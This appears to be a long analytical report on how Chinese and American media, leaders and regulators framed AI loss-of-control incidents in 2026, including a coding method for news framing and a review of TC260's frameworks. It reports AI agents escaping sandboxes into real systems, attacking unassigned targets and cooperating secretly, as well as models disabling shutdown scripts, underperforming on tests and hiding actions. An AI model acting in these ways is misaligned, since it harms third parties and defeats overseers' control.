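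The collections also draw on one another. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is an entry about news coverage of the 698 cases found on X. The monitor thus counts a study of hundreds of incidents as a single incident, and anyone who adds up the collections will count some events twice. The OECD's figures are better suited to measuring attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses them this way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage.

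### A test with 80 articles

Two bilingual readers could learn more about Chinese and English framing from 80 articles than from any of these databases. They would choose one incident, such as OpenAI's admission of 21 July, and a fixed period, such as the following three days. They would list the outlets before looking at any headlines, then match 40 Chinese articles with 40 English ones by type, pairing news agency reports with each other and technology site articles with each other.

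Copies of the same Reuters or Xinhua text should count once, because otherwise one editor's decision could account for half the sample. The readers should record each outlet's owner as well as its language. They should use archived copies where possible, since censors may have deleted some articles and editors may have rewritten others.

Each reader, or coder, then answers four questions about every article. Three follow Entman's definition of a frame fairly closely. The fourth is about nationality instead of moral judgement, which is much harder to code consistently.

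| Question | Possible answers | Rule for difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts in the headline? | Agent or model; developer; unknown attacker; other | Ignore verbs of speech. In "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue", the model acts |
| What is the main cause? | The agent's behaviour; the company's handling of the test; none given | If the article gives both, choose the one that comes first |
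| Does the article give the developer's nationality? | Yes; no | Check only the headline and first paragraph. "US AI" counts, but "Silicon Valley" doesn't |
| What is the main remedy? | Engineering; national law; international agreement; caution by users; other; none | Count only a recommendation by the writer or a quoted speaker |

The coders should read the articles in their original language, because a translator may have turned 失控 ("lost control") into "went rogue". They should practise on articles about a different incident and settle the coding rules before starting the sample. They then work separately, without discussing their answers.

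### Measuring agreement

Two coders will agree on some articles by luck, especially if one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The numbers below are invented to show how two coders might answer the question about the main cause. The brackets give the figures for English articles first, then Chinese.

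| | Coder B: agent | Coder B: company | Coder B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: agent** | 30 (17 + 13) | 5 (1 + 4) | 1 (0 + 1) | 36 (18 + 18) |
| **Coder A: company** | 3 (1 + 2) | 20 (11 + 9) | 3 (1 + 2) | 26 (13 + 13) |
| **Coder A: none** | 1 (0 + 1) | 3 (1 + 2) | 14 (8 + 6) | 18 (9 + 9) |
| **Total** | 34 (18 + 16) | 28 (13 + 15) | 18 (9 + 9) | 80 (40 + 40) |

The coders agree on the articles along the diagonal, which number 30 + 20 + 14 = 64. Observed agreement is therefore 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80. To find chance agreement, multiply the two coders' totals for each answer, add the results and divide by 80 squared:

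(36 × 34 + 26 × 28 + 18 × 18) ÷ 6,400 = 0.356

κ = (0.80 − 0.356) ÷ (1 − 0.356) = 0.69

In the study of posts on X, the two human reviewers' agreement was 0.70 on a version of kappa designed for ordered scores. A common rule of thumb describes anything from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement.

Calculated separately for each language, the figure is 0.84 for the English articles but only 0.54 for the Chinese ones, a gap that the combined figure hides. Coder A finds that 13 articles in each language blame the company, while Coder B finds 13 in English and 15 in Chinese. A small difference between the two media systems could therefore come entirely from the choice of coder. The Chinese articles may have been harder to code because headlines with 失控 often leave the cause open. The coders would need to find out why, then improve the rule and try it on new articles.

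Kappa can also be misleading when an answer is rare. Suppose the two coders agree that 36 of the 40 English articles don't give OpenAI's nationality, and each finds it in two articles where the other doesn't. They agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa is about −0.05, because they would be expected to agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance. Publishing the full table for each question lets readers see when this has happened.

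Eighty articles would not be a large sample even if the coding were perfect. If about half the articles in each language blame the agent, a difference of less than roughly 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is greater when many articles rely on the same company statement. To see whether the developer's nationality matters, the coders would have to repeat the test with a Chinese developer's agent. Kimi K3's escape is the obvious choice because outlets in both languages covered it within days.

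## Warnings of lost control as an argument between the United States and China

Most people in China and the United States who spoke about the risk of losing control of AI were also making a point about the other country. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down before their systems got out of control. Both governments dismissed the idea two days later. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Yet Chinese leaders had been warning about loss of control all summer, and Trump accepted some guardrails in November.

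### Three warnings from Chinese leaders

Premier Li Qiang spoke in June at Summer Davos, an international business conference in Dalian. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, an AI-generated database entry, reports him arguing that AI is advancing so fast that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments put off regulation, so countries should act quickly on global governance. His argument applies whoever builds the AI, so it isn't really a claim about the United States. But it leaves out the option of slowing the technology down, which matters because international rules usually take years.

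In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. At the White House on 24 September he used almost the same words, adding that "we" have both the capability and the responsibility to manage AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

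Xi's formula requires human control of AI but doesn't limit how fast AI is developed or specify which humans should control it. A government that supervises its AI companies, a company that can switch off its model and a user who approves each step could all claim to comply. This makes the formula weak as policy but easy for other countries to accept, which was useful in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

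State Security Minister Chen Yixin was more specific about the source of the danger, writing in a government outlet on 13 September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. His ministry had already warned the public about foreign AI tools in August. Chen seems to assume that these models are very good at hacking and that China's essential networks are vulnerable to them. He concluded that China must strengthen AI security across the board.

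The danger Chen describes differs from loss of control, because a foreign intelligence service could use these models to attack China while keeping them under control throughout. The Hugging Face break-in still supports his case, because it showed that American AI agents could break into an organisation that nobody had told them to attack. But any capable attacker could exploit a software flaw in a power station, including one using a downloaded Chinese model. Chen's conclusion would be just as sound if the models were not American, and officials who worry only about American models may miss other attackers. He could fairly reply that American models are currently better at hacking, as the tests of Kimi K3 indicated.

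### The "American disease"

Two weeks before Chen's article, the CCTV commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian published its long essay on Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) begins with Amodei's prediction that AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful", then asks how a company so convinced that it was saving humanity came to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony.

The author diagnoses 美国病 (Měiguó bìng), the "American disease". ChinaTalk explains that the author groups Amodei with Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. In the author's view, both men combine a belief in all-powerful AI with talk of democracy, and so justify letting Silicon Valley decide humanity's future. The author doesn't accuse Anthropic of lying, but says the company "genuinely believes it is right" and considers this lack of self-doubt the greatest danger.

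The argument about safety runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever defines AI safety decides which models count as unsafe.
2. An American company that writes the definition will always find its competitors unsafe.
3. Anthropic is too sure of its own goodness to notice that it is doing this.
4. Therefore no single company or country should write the definition, and the world needs a scientific one "that both sides can accept".

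Because the author grants that Anthropic is sincere, the company can't answer by proving its good intentions. The conclusion's demand for a definition both sides accept also seems reasonable, but it gives each side a veto. A government that wants no limits on its own companies could reject definitions for years while appearing to support the search for one.

An example in the essay also shows how hard it would be to apply a shared definition. China's industry ministry had publicly named Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a serious risk, saying it could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. A Chinese authority was calling an American competitor's product unsafe, which is what the essay accuses Americans of doing to Chinese models. The ministry's charge was specific enough for an outsider to check, but the two governments would still have to agree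 on who that outsider should be.

The author also treats Anthropic as an effective tool of Washington's AI arms race, although the company has had a serious dispute with the US government. Other Chinese commentators have explained how both can be true. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several argue that American technology companies use talk of national security to show how important they are, and that this talk also strengthens the state's claim to control them.

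### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Training would continue. He considers a slowdown proposed in 2023 premature, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the problem. His argument for one now can be set out as follows:

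1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been improving much faster, mainly because AI helps to build the next AI.
2. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task. A more capable group with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.
3. With an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.
4. Competition pushes companies and countries to keep going, so they need to slow down together.
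5. Therefore companies should let evaluators in, democracies should coordinate limits, and their governments should then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would score more than 75 on Apollo Research's scale, well into bounded loss of control. He admits that the July incident did minimal economic damage. His forecast depends on the agents' abilities growing quickly and their faults staying about as bad, and the first assumption is easier to support than the second. He also calls the agents "a fanatically devoted collective", a stronger description than METR's investigators needed, since some agents may simply have mistaken each other's messages for instructions.

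In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown through international agreement, according to IFP, an American think tank. Amodei's essay attracted more attention in China because it also discussed the US rivalry with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He also wanted to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible".

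On 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on how the United States could stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed".

Pacing and chip controls are consistent with each other as American policy. A country with a long lead can slow down and stay ahead, and the controls protect it against a rival that refuses to slow down. But they make a poor offer to China. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. He thinks Washington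 should use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that the controls may speed up China's own chip industry and move supply chains beyond the reach of future controls. How useful the controls are depends partly on how soon AI becomes decisive. They may hold for as long as they are needed if that takes two or three years, but if it takes a decade or more, China may have its own chips by then and the controls will have achieved little. The rapid progress of 2026 supports Amodei on this point.

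His choice of words may also make the public at home less willing to cooperate with China. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter from a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The writer concedes that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. But leaders in a democracy need some public support for a deal, so Amodei may be making his own third step harder at home as well as in Beijing.

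By early December, Amodei had published a second essay, with principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. American lawmakers could adopt most of these without waiting for China.

### The "Cold War" reply

*Global Times* answered the first essay within two days. In an editorial, which The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes, the newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook" against China. It followed this with a longer investigation, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Together they make this case:

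1. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down and wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China.
2. These two measures together would preserve the American lead.
3. The American companies calling for a slowdown are still adding computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares.
4. Therefore safety is a cover for dominating the market and containing China.

The premises are largely accurate, and American critics of Anthropic have used similar ones. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the criticism of commercial racing but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion. Yuyuan Tantian had used the same figure two weeks earlier for much the same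 purpose.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can both fear a technology and profit from it. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators in without waiting for its competitors or for China, which does nothing to contain anyone. More importantly, Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether agents can get out of control. *Global Times* partly concedes this when it writes that legitimate safety concerns require global discussion. Fudan University's analysis of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause was more balanced, examining both the technical and the commercial concerns. In a separate analysis, Fudan found that Amodei's policy proposals "overlap closely" with his company's interests. That overlap is a reason to check the proposals carefully, but it doesn't prove that the safety case is false.

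China's commerce ministry went further and called the essay proof that "the US" was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump's rejection of the proposal makes that reading hard to defend. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher interviewed by *Global Times*, argued more subtly that the more people talk about AI as deciding the fate of countries, the more its makers look like "strategic infrastructure" rather than normal businesses. A Chinese official who thinks this way will read an Anthropic essay as a semi-official document even if the president disagrees with it.

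The newspaper also used loss of control to argue for including China, claiming in its editorial that shutting the country out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This could be right if isolated researchers repeat mistakes that others have already made. But chip controls also limit how many powerful agents Chinese companies can train and run, which might reduce the number of escapes. *Global Times* would have to show that losing cooperation raises the risk more than limiting computing power lowers it.

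### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Many American opponents of a slowdown also start from China. In July Trump said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". On 14 September he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that he wanted to keep the American lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side. The argument has a simple structure:

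1. The country that leads in AI will have a decisive advantage over all others.
2. China won't slow down just because the United States does.
3. If only the United States slows down, China will take the lead.
4. Therefore the United States shouldn't slow down.

This reply partly misses Amodei's position, since he wants to slow down without giving up the lead and calls China's possible refusal his "toughest dilemma". It is much stronger against anyone who wants the United States to stop alone. Even Bauschard (2026), who dislikes talk of a race, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the country can't simply stop while China continues.

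Bauschard disputes the claim, shared by Amodei and Trump, that the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. He asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why factories, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant. This is a problem for the whole argument, because the more powerful AI has to be for the race to matter so much, the more dangerous it is to win with a system that nobody can control.

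If commercial interest discredits Amodei's call to slow down, it also discredits many calls to speed up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The defence department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won lucrative contracts.

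Trump's position on AI risk shifted between September and November 2026, but less than his language did. In mid-September he called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax". In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg covered that speech in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

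These statements conflict less than they seem to, because someone can think extinction far-fetched and still want protection against hackers. In both September and November, Trump judged guardrails by whether they would make the United States lose its lead, but by November he seemed to think some could be adopted without that happening.

### How a government can fear a race and stay in it

China's government warned of lost control and rejected a slowdown within the same few months. These positions are consistent if the government believes speed is not the main cause of lost control. A government that blames closed models, or a few companies with too much power, will want openness and shared rules before slower progress. But even a government that thinks speed is dangerous may have reason not to slow down, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

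Suppose that an AI disaster would cost each of two countries 100 points. Falling behind the other country costs 10 points, and getting ahead of it gains 10. The risk of disaster is 10 percent if both countries go fast, 6 percent if only one slows down, and 2 percent if both do. These are the expected results for country A:

| Country A | Country B | Expected cost of disaster | Gain or loss of position | Total for A |
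|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Slow | Fast | −6 | −10 | −16 |
| Fast | Slow | −6 | +10 | +4 |
| Slow | Slow | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Slow, and stays behind | Slow, and stays ahead | −2 | −10 | −12 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does, because −10 is better than −16 and 4 is better than −2. B has the same choice, so both go fast and end up with −10, although both would prefer −2. A's government could therefore sincerely warn of a one in ten chance of disaster and still refuse to slow down alone. Slowing alone reduces the risk by 4 percentage points, which justifies losing 10 points only if the loss from a disaster would be more than 250 points, or 25 times the loss from falling behind.

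The last row, in which both countries slow down but the United States keeps its lead, is closest to what Amodei offers China. This is worth −12 to A, which is worse than racing on equal terms, so a country in China's position could share all of Amodei's fears and still reject his offer. If A expected to lose the race, racing would be worth −20 and accepting the offer would be better. China's answer therefore depends a lot on whether it expects to catch up, and some Chinese commentators sound confident that it will. In July *Global Times* wrote that Chinese models were going "toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and that American panic made sense.

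Real governments don't score outcomes in points, and a disaster might hurt one country more than the other, but it is fairly safe to assume that it would hurt both. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a catastrophic failure of control would affect countries inside and outside an American-led coalition alike. It adds that a system that leaves out large parts of the world will struggle with verification. A country that slows down without being able to check on its rival risks ending up with −16 instead of −2. According to the CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic has written that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

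Individuals can reason in the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that AI would soon match him at the specialised programming he had spent years learning. He kept building it because he thought other companies would do so anyway and end his career. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which spread widely in September. Liu most feared a different loss of control, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to be one of them. His distrust of Anthropic resembles that of *Global Times*, but he was writing on a personal blog and worried in passing about censors, which suggests that state media didn't have to invent this distrust, though they may have encouraged it.

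### Is Beijing's concern sincere?

Some of the evidence that China's warnings are sincere predates the current dispute. In September 2024, a safety framework released under China's internet regulator mentioned AI that might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. This was nearly two years before the Hugging Face break-in, when the warning was much less useful for criticising American companies. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. He said this after the publication of Framework 3.0, which covers autonomous agents and self-improving AI.

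The diplomatic reading fits the leaders' speeches better. Li and Xi spoke at international conferences and at the White House, and their words committed China to very little. Warning about humanity's future presents China as a responsible power without burdening Chinese companies. It also supports China's claim to a larger role in making the rules. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote before the summit that Washington wanted rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage, while China only wanted a fairer voice. Meanwhile, China's Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main development strategy, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent.

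Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, argues that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action, which accounts for both sets of facts. He compares the situation to Chinese climate policy a decade ago, presumably because Beijing did much more about coal once smog had become a problem for its own citizens. ChinaTalk largely agrees, and thinks Beijing expects AI-driven cyberattacks to reach China eventually but doesn't yet feel much urgency.

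On this view, Chinese officials can believe what they say about loss of control and still rank the risk below growth and catching up with the United States. This seems the most likely explanation. Trump ranked the risk in roughly the same way in November, when he would accept guardrails only if they preserved the American lead.

Chen Yixin's article is compatible with Chan's argument, even though a minister who worries about Chinese infrastructure is already treating AI as a domestic problem. Chen named American models, and China can defend its networks against those without restraining any Chinese laboratory. The comparison with climate policy is imperfect because smog built up visibly over years, while OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. ROME and the agents at Chengdu Zoo gave China a chance to learn from small incidents, but a government that waits for a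 serious incident at home may not get such a chance first.

Su thinks China's centralised authority could help it respond to an AI disaster faster than the United States. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss of control. If Beijing delayed a powerful Chinese model until its developer had shown it could stop the model's agents, at some cost to the company, that would be better evidence of its priorities than another speech.

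## How the incidents entered rules

Most of the rules that governments applied to escaped agents in 2026 were written before the escapes. California passed its AI incident reporting law in 2025, the European Union published its code of practice the same year, and TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, had been writing about AI beyond human control since 2024. The news from July 2026 may therefore have had little influence on a rule published that September. The best way to check is to compare the rule with what the same officials had written earlier.

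### Loss of control in three Chinese frameworks

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee presented the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), as a way to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers. This version treated loss of control as a future risk. TC260 could not rule out that a self-aware AI would one day compete with humans for control, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes Version 1.0 as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

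In September 2025 the committee added a trigger to the scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence. It also added a governance principle about trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the second version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

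Other Chinese experts treated loss of control as less urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by CAICT, a state think tank, that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave data leaks from chatbots a medium priority. It gave self-aware AI and loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though it would be very great, was unlikely to come soon.

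Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies. The announcement mentions new trends and challenges but no incident.

| Text | What gets out of control | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | A self-aware AI that seeks power | Possibly in the future |
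| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Much the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Possibly in the future |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Agents in operation | Now |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Agents that enter real outside systems; perhaps also AI that improves itself | Now, with worse to come |

The main change in 3.0 is that TC260 now treats loss of control as a present risk rather than a future one. An expert commentary on the regulator's website had explained the 2025 principle as protection against an AI that breaks loose and threatens human survival. In principle 1.5 of the 2026 version, TC260 names agents' behaviour getting out of control as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Human survival remains in principle 1.1 as one of several things to protect, along with the public's rights and national security.

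The preface addresses the larger danger that AI will improve itself beyond human control. It says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, while the summary above Thorbecke's column in The Korea Times says only that AI "may" show one. But the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" and sets no limit on the pace of AI development. A page later, TC260 describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority", though it also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

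The preface and the principle also concern different problems. OpenAI's agents didn't improve themselves before they broke into Hugging Face, and a system can improve itself without leaving its sandbox. A company could comply fully with principle 1.5 and still be building the kind of AI the preface warns about.

### What Beijing had already written in May

China had official guidelines on agents two months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published on 8 May, the regulator issued them with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. The guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The three agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside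 data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

The items next to operational loss of control are all faults in a working product, which an engineer could look for and repair. The term therefore probably means something closer to what Apollo Research calls a deviation than to the self-aware AI of Framework 1.0. The agencies also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

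Reuters wrote that the guidelines "require" developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the softer bilingual text that Sinocism published, the sentence comes under a heading about improving toolchains, in a chapter on laying the foundations for development, and it doesn't name anyone who has to do this or set a deadline. It reads more like an industrial plan than an order. The agencies do support mandatory standards in some fields, including healthcare, transport and public security.

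Beijing had several reasons to write about agents that spring, none of which depended on an agent having escaped into another company's servers. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, had asked for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 plan. Just over two weeks before the guidelines appeared, the authorities had blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes agents, which suggests they saw agents as a strategic industry. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Anthropic's Mythos with putting AI safety back on the US-China agenda in May.

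### The summer's incidents in Framework 3.0

TC260 illustrates some of the risks in Framework 3.0 with boxes of examples. The first box, on unexpected autonomous behaviour, cites "industry reports" about three kinds of case. Some models refused an order to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could finish their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third kind of case, models trying to raise their test scores used flaws or wrong settings in their environment to break out of isolation and intrude into real outside systems.

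The second box is about agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. TC260 says that when a model has network access and can run programs, strange reasoning can turn directly into a real operation if behavioural limits, sandbox isolation and live monitoring are too weak. It adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test limits and connected to outside networks.

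TC260 names no company in these passages, but it is fairly easy to find public cases that fit.

| Passage in Framework 3.0 | Closest public case | First public |
|---|---|---|
| A model disables the script that should shut it down | Palisade Research's tests of OpenAI's o3 | 2025 |
| A model does worse on purpose in a test | Apollo Research's tests of several American models | 2024 |
| A model takes permissions and resources without authorisation | ROME, at a laboratory associated with Alibaba; later OpenAI's agents | Late 2025 |
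| A model seeking a better score exploits a flaw and enters real systems | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| A model gets out through a wrong setting and enters real systems | Claude, in Anthropic's tests | July 2026 |

Examples like the first two were already available to TC260 when it wrote Framework 2.0, so they aren't evidence that the summer's events changed anything. But the sentence about real outside systems combines a test score, a flaw in the environment and a real victim, which matches the Hugging Face break-in so closely that it is hard to think of another source. The sentence comes last in its list, after the words "in addition", and looks like a late insertion, although the writer might just have put the most dramatic case at the end.

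The phrase "flaws or wrong settings" is more carefully worded than many headlines. It covers both the barrier that OpenAI's agents broke and the connection that people had left open for Claude. Kimi K3 also used a wrong setting to improve its score, but it didn't enter anyone's system, so the sentence containing the phrase doesn't quite describe the Chinese case. Standards committees seldom name companies, and TC260 may also have had a diplomatic reason not to, because it published the framework ten days before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

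By then the committee had plenty of cases to choose from. The Paper's *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (2026) ("Agents 'break out of jail': how to guard against the risk?") lists many of them. Meta disclosed an incident in August, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three real websites during a test in May. The Paper also warns that some of these cases came from test environments that had internet access by mistake.

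The three weaknesses that TC260 lists in the second box are nearly the same as the conditions that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American organization, had found in the Hugging Face, Claude and British incidents. The two bodies may have reached their lists separately, since anyone who reads the companies' statements would notice the same things.

TC260's discussion of unreliable safety mechanisms is a less obvious match. TC260 complains that the maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, that outsiders can't easily audit them, and that they are poor at telling one situation from another. Huang Wenhong also made the last complaint in July, after American services had refused to help Hugging Face read its attack logs. The security ministry had made the point about outsiders. TC260 is more even-handed than either, because it says in the next sentence that users can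 remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can then repair every copy.

TC260's main list of agent risks omits one major finding, secret cooperation between agents. The list's four categories are misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. METR's investigators had described the cooperation in detail on 26 August, and *Science and Technology Daily* had made it the centre of its report. The committee may have finished the list before the investigators published. Its most detailed treatment of agents is a separate risk-management framework in a nine-page appendix, which makes up nearly a fifth of the Chinese text.

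### How much force the framework has

Framework 3.0 may affect how officials treat a company even though it is not legally binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies when supervising them. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) printed an English version of the interview that used "benchmark" instead of "ruler". Wen also thought that companies would gain users' trust by following the framework.

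The framework matters because the regulator behind it also has binding powers over AI services. A developer that needs the regulator's approval for a chatbot has good reason to follow its advice on agents. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-part system of checks: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine a selection. The report says companies should be able to discover, locate and deal with problems, but it doesn't say they should tell the public. A member of an industry association suggested passing information about incidents to client organisations and security firms.

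A Chinese regulation in force since November 2025 requires network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours. TC260 had also issued guidance on classifying and responding to AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers that guidance and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law. These rules send information to officials, so a Chinese AI agent could cause a serious incident, and its developer could report it correctly, without any journalist hearing of it.

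More steps followed in November. The only convenient list of them is in 极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), which promotes the security product of a company that benefits if regulation looks urgent. It reports that 20 organisations launched a voluntary pact on agents on 4 November, covering monitoring, control of behaviour and automatic cut-offs. It also reports that two days later the industry ministry brought devices with built-in agents under its rules for connecting equipment to networks, and a state research institute put "unauthorised autonomous action" on a list of ten risks.

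Huang had asked for almost the same safeguards in July, but the three agencies had already done so in May, when they wrote about detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The pact looks like the next step in a plan that was already under way. A general AI law may come later, and the October briefing of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentions drafts by Chinese experts.

### Washington: access first, disclosure later

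The American federal government began by seeking access to models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

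A check before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Nearly all the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the 30-day period would never have started. The danger arose while the company was testing the model, and an access rule can make testing before release even more important.

The government turned to disclosure in October, after a much smaller incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode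 to the government.

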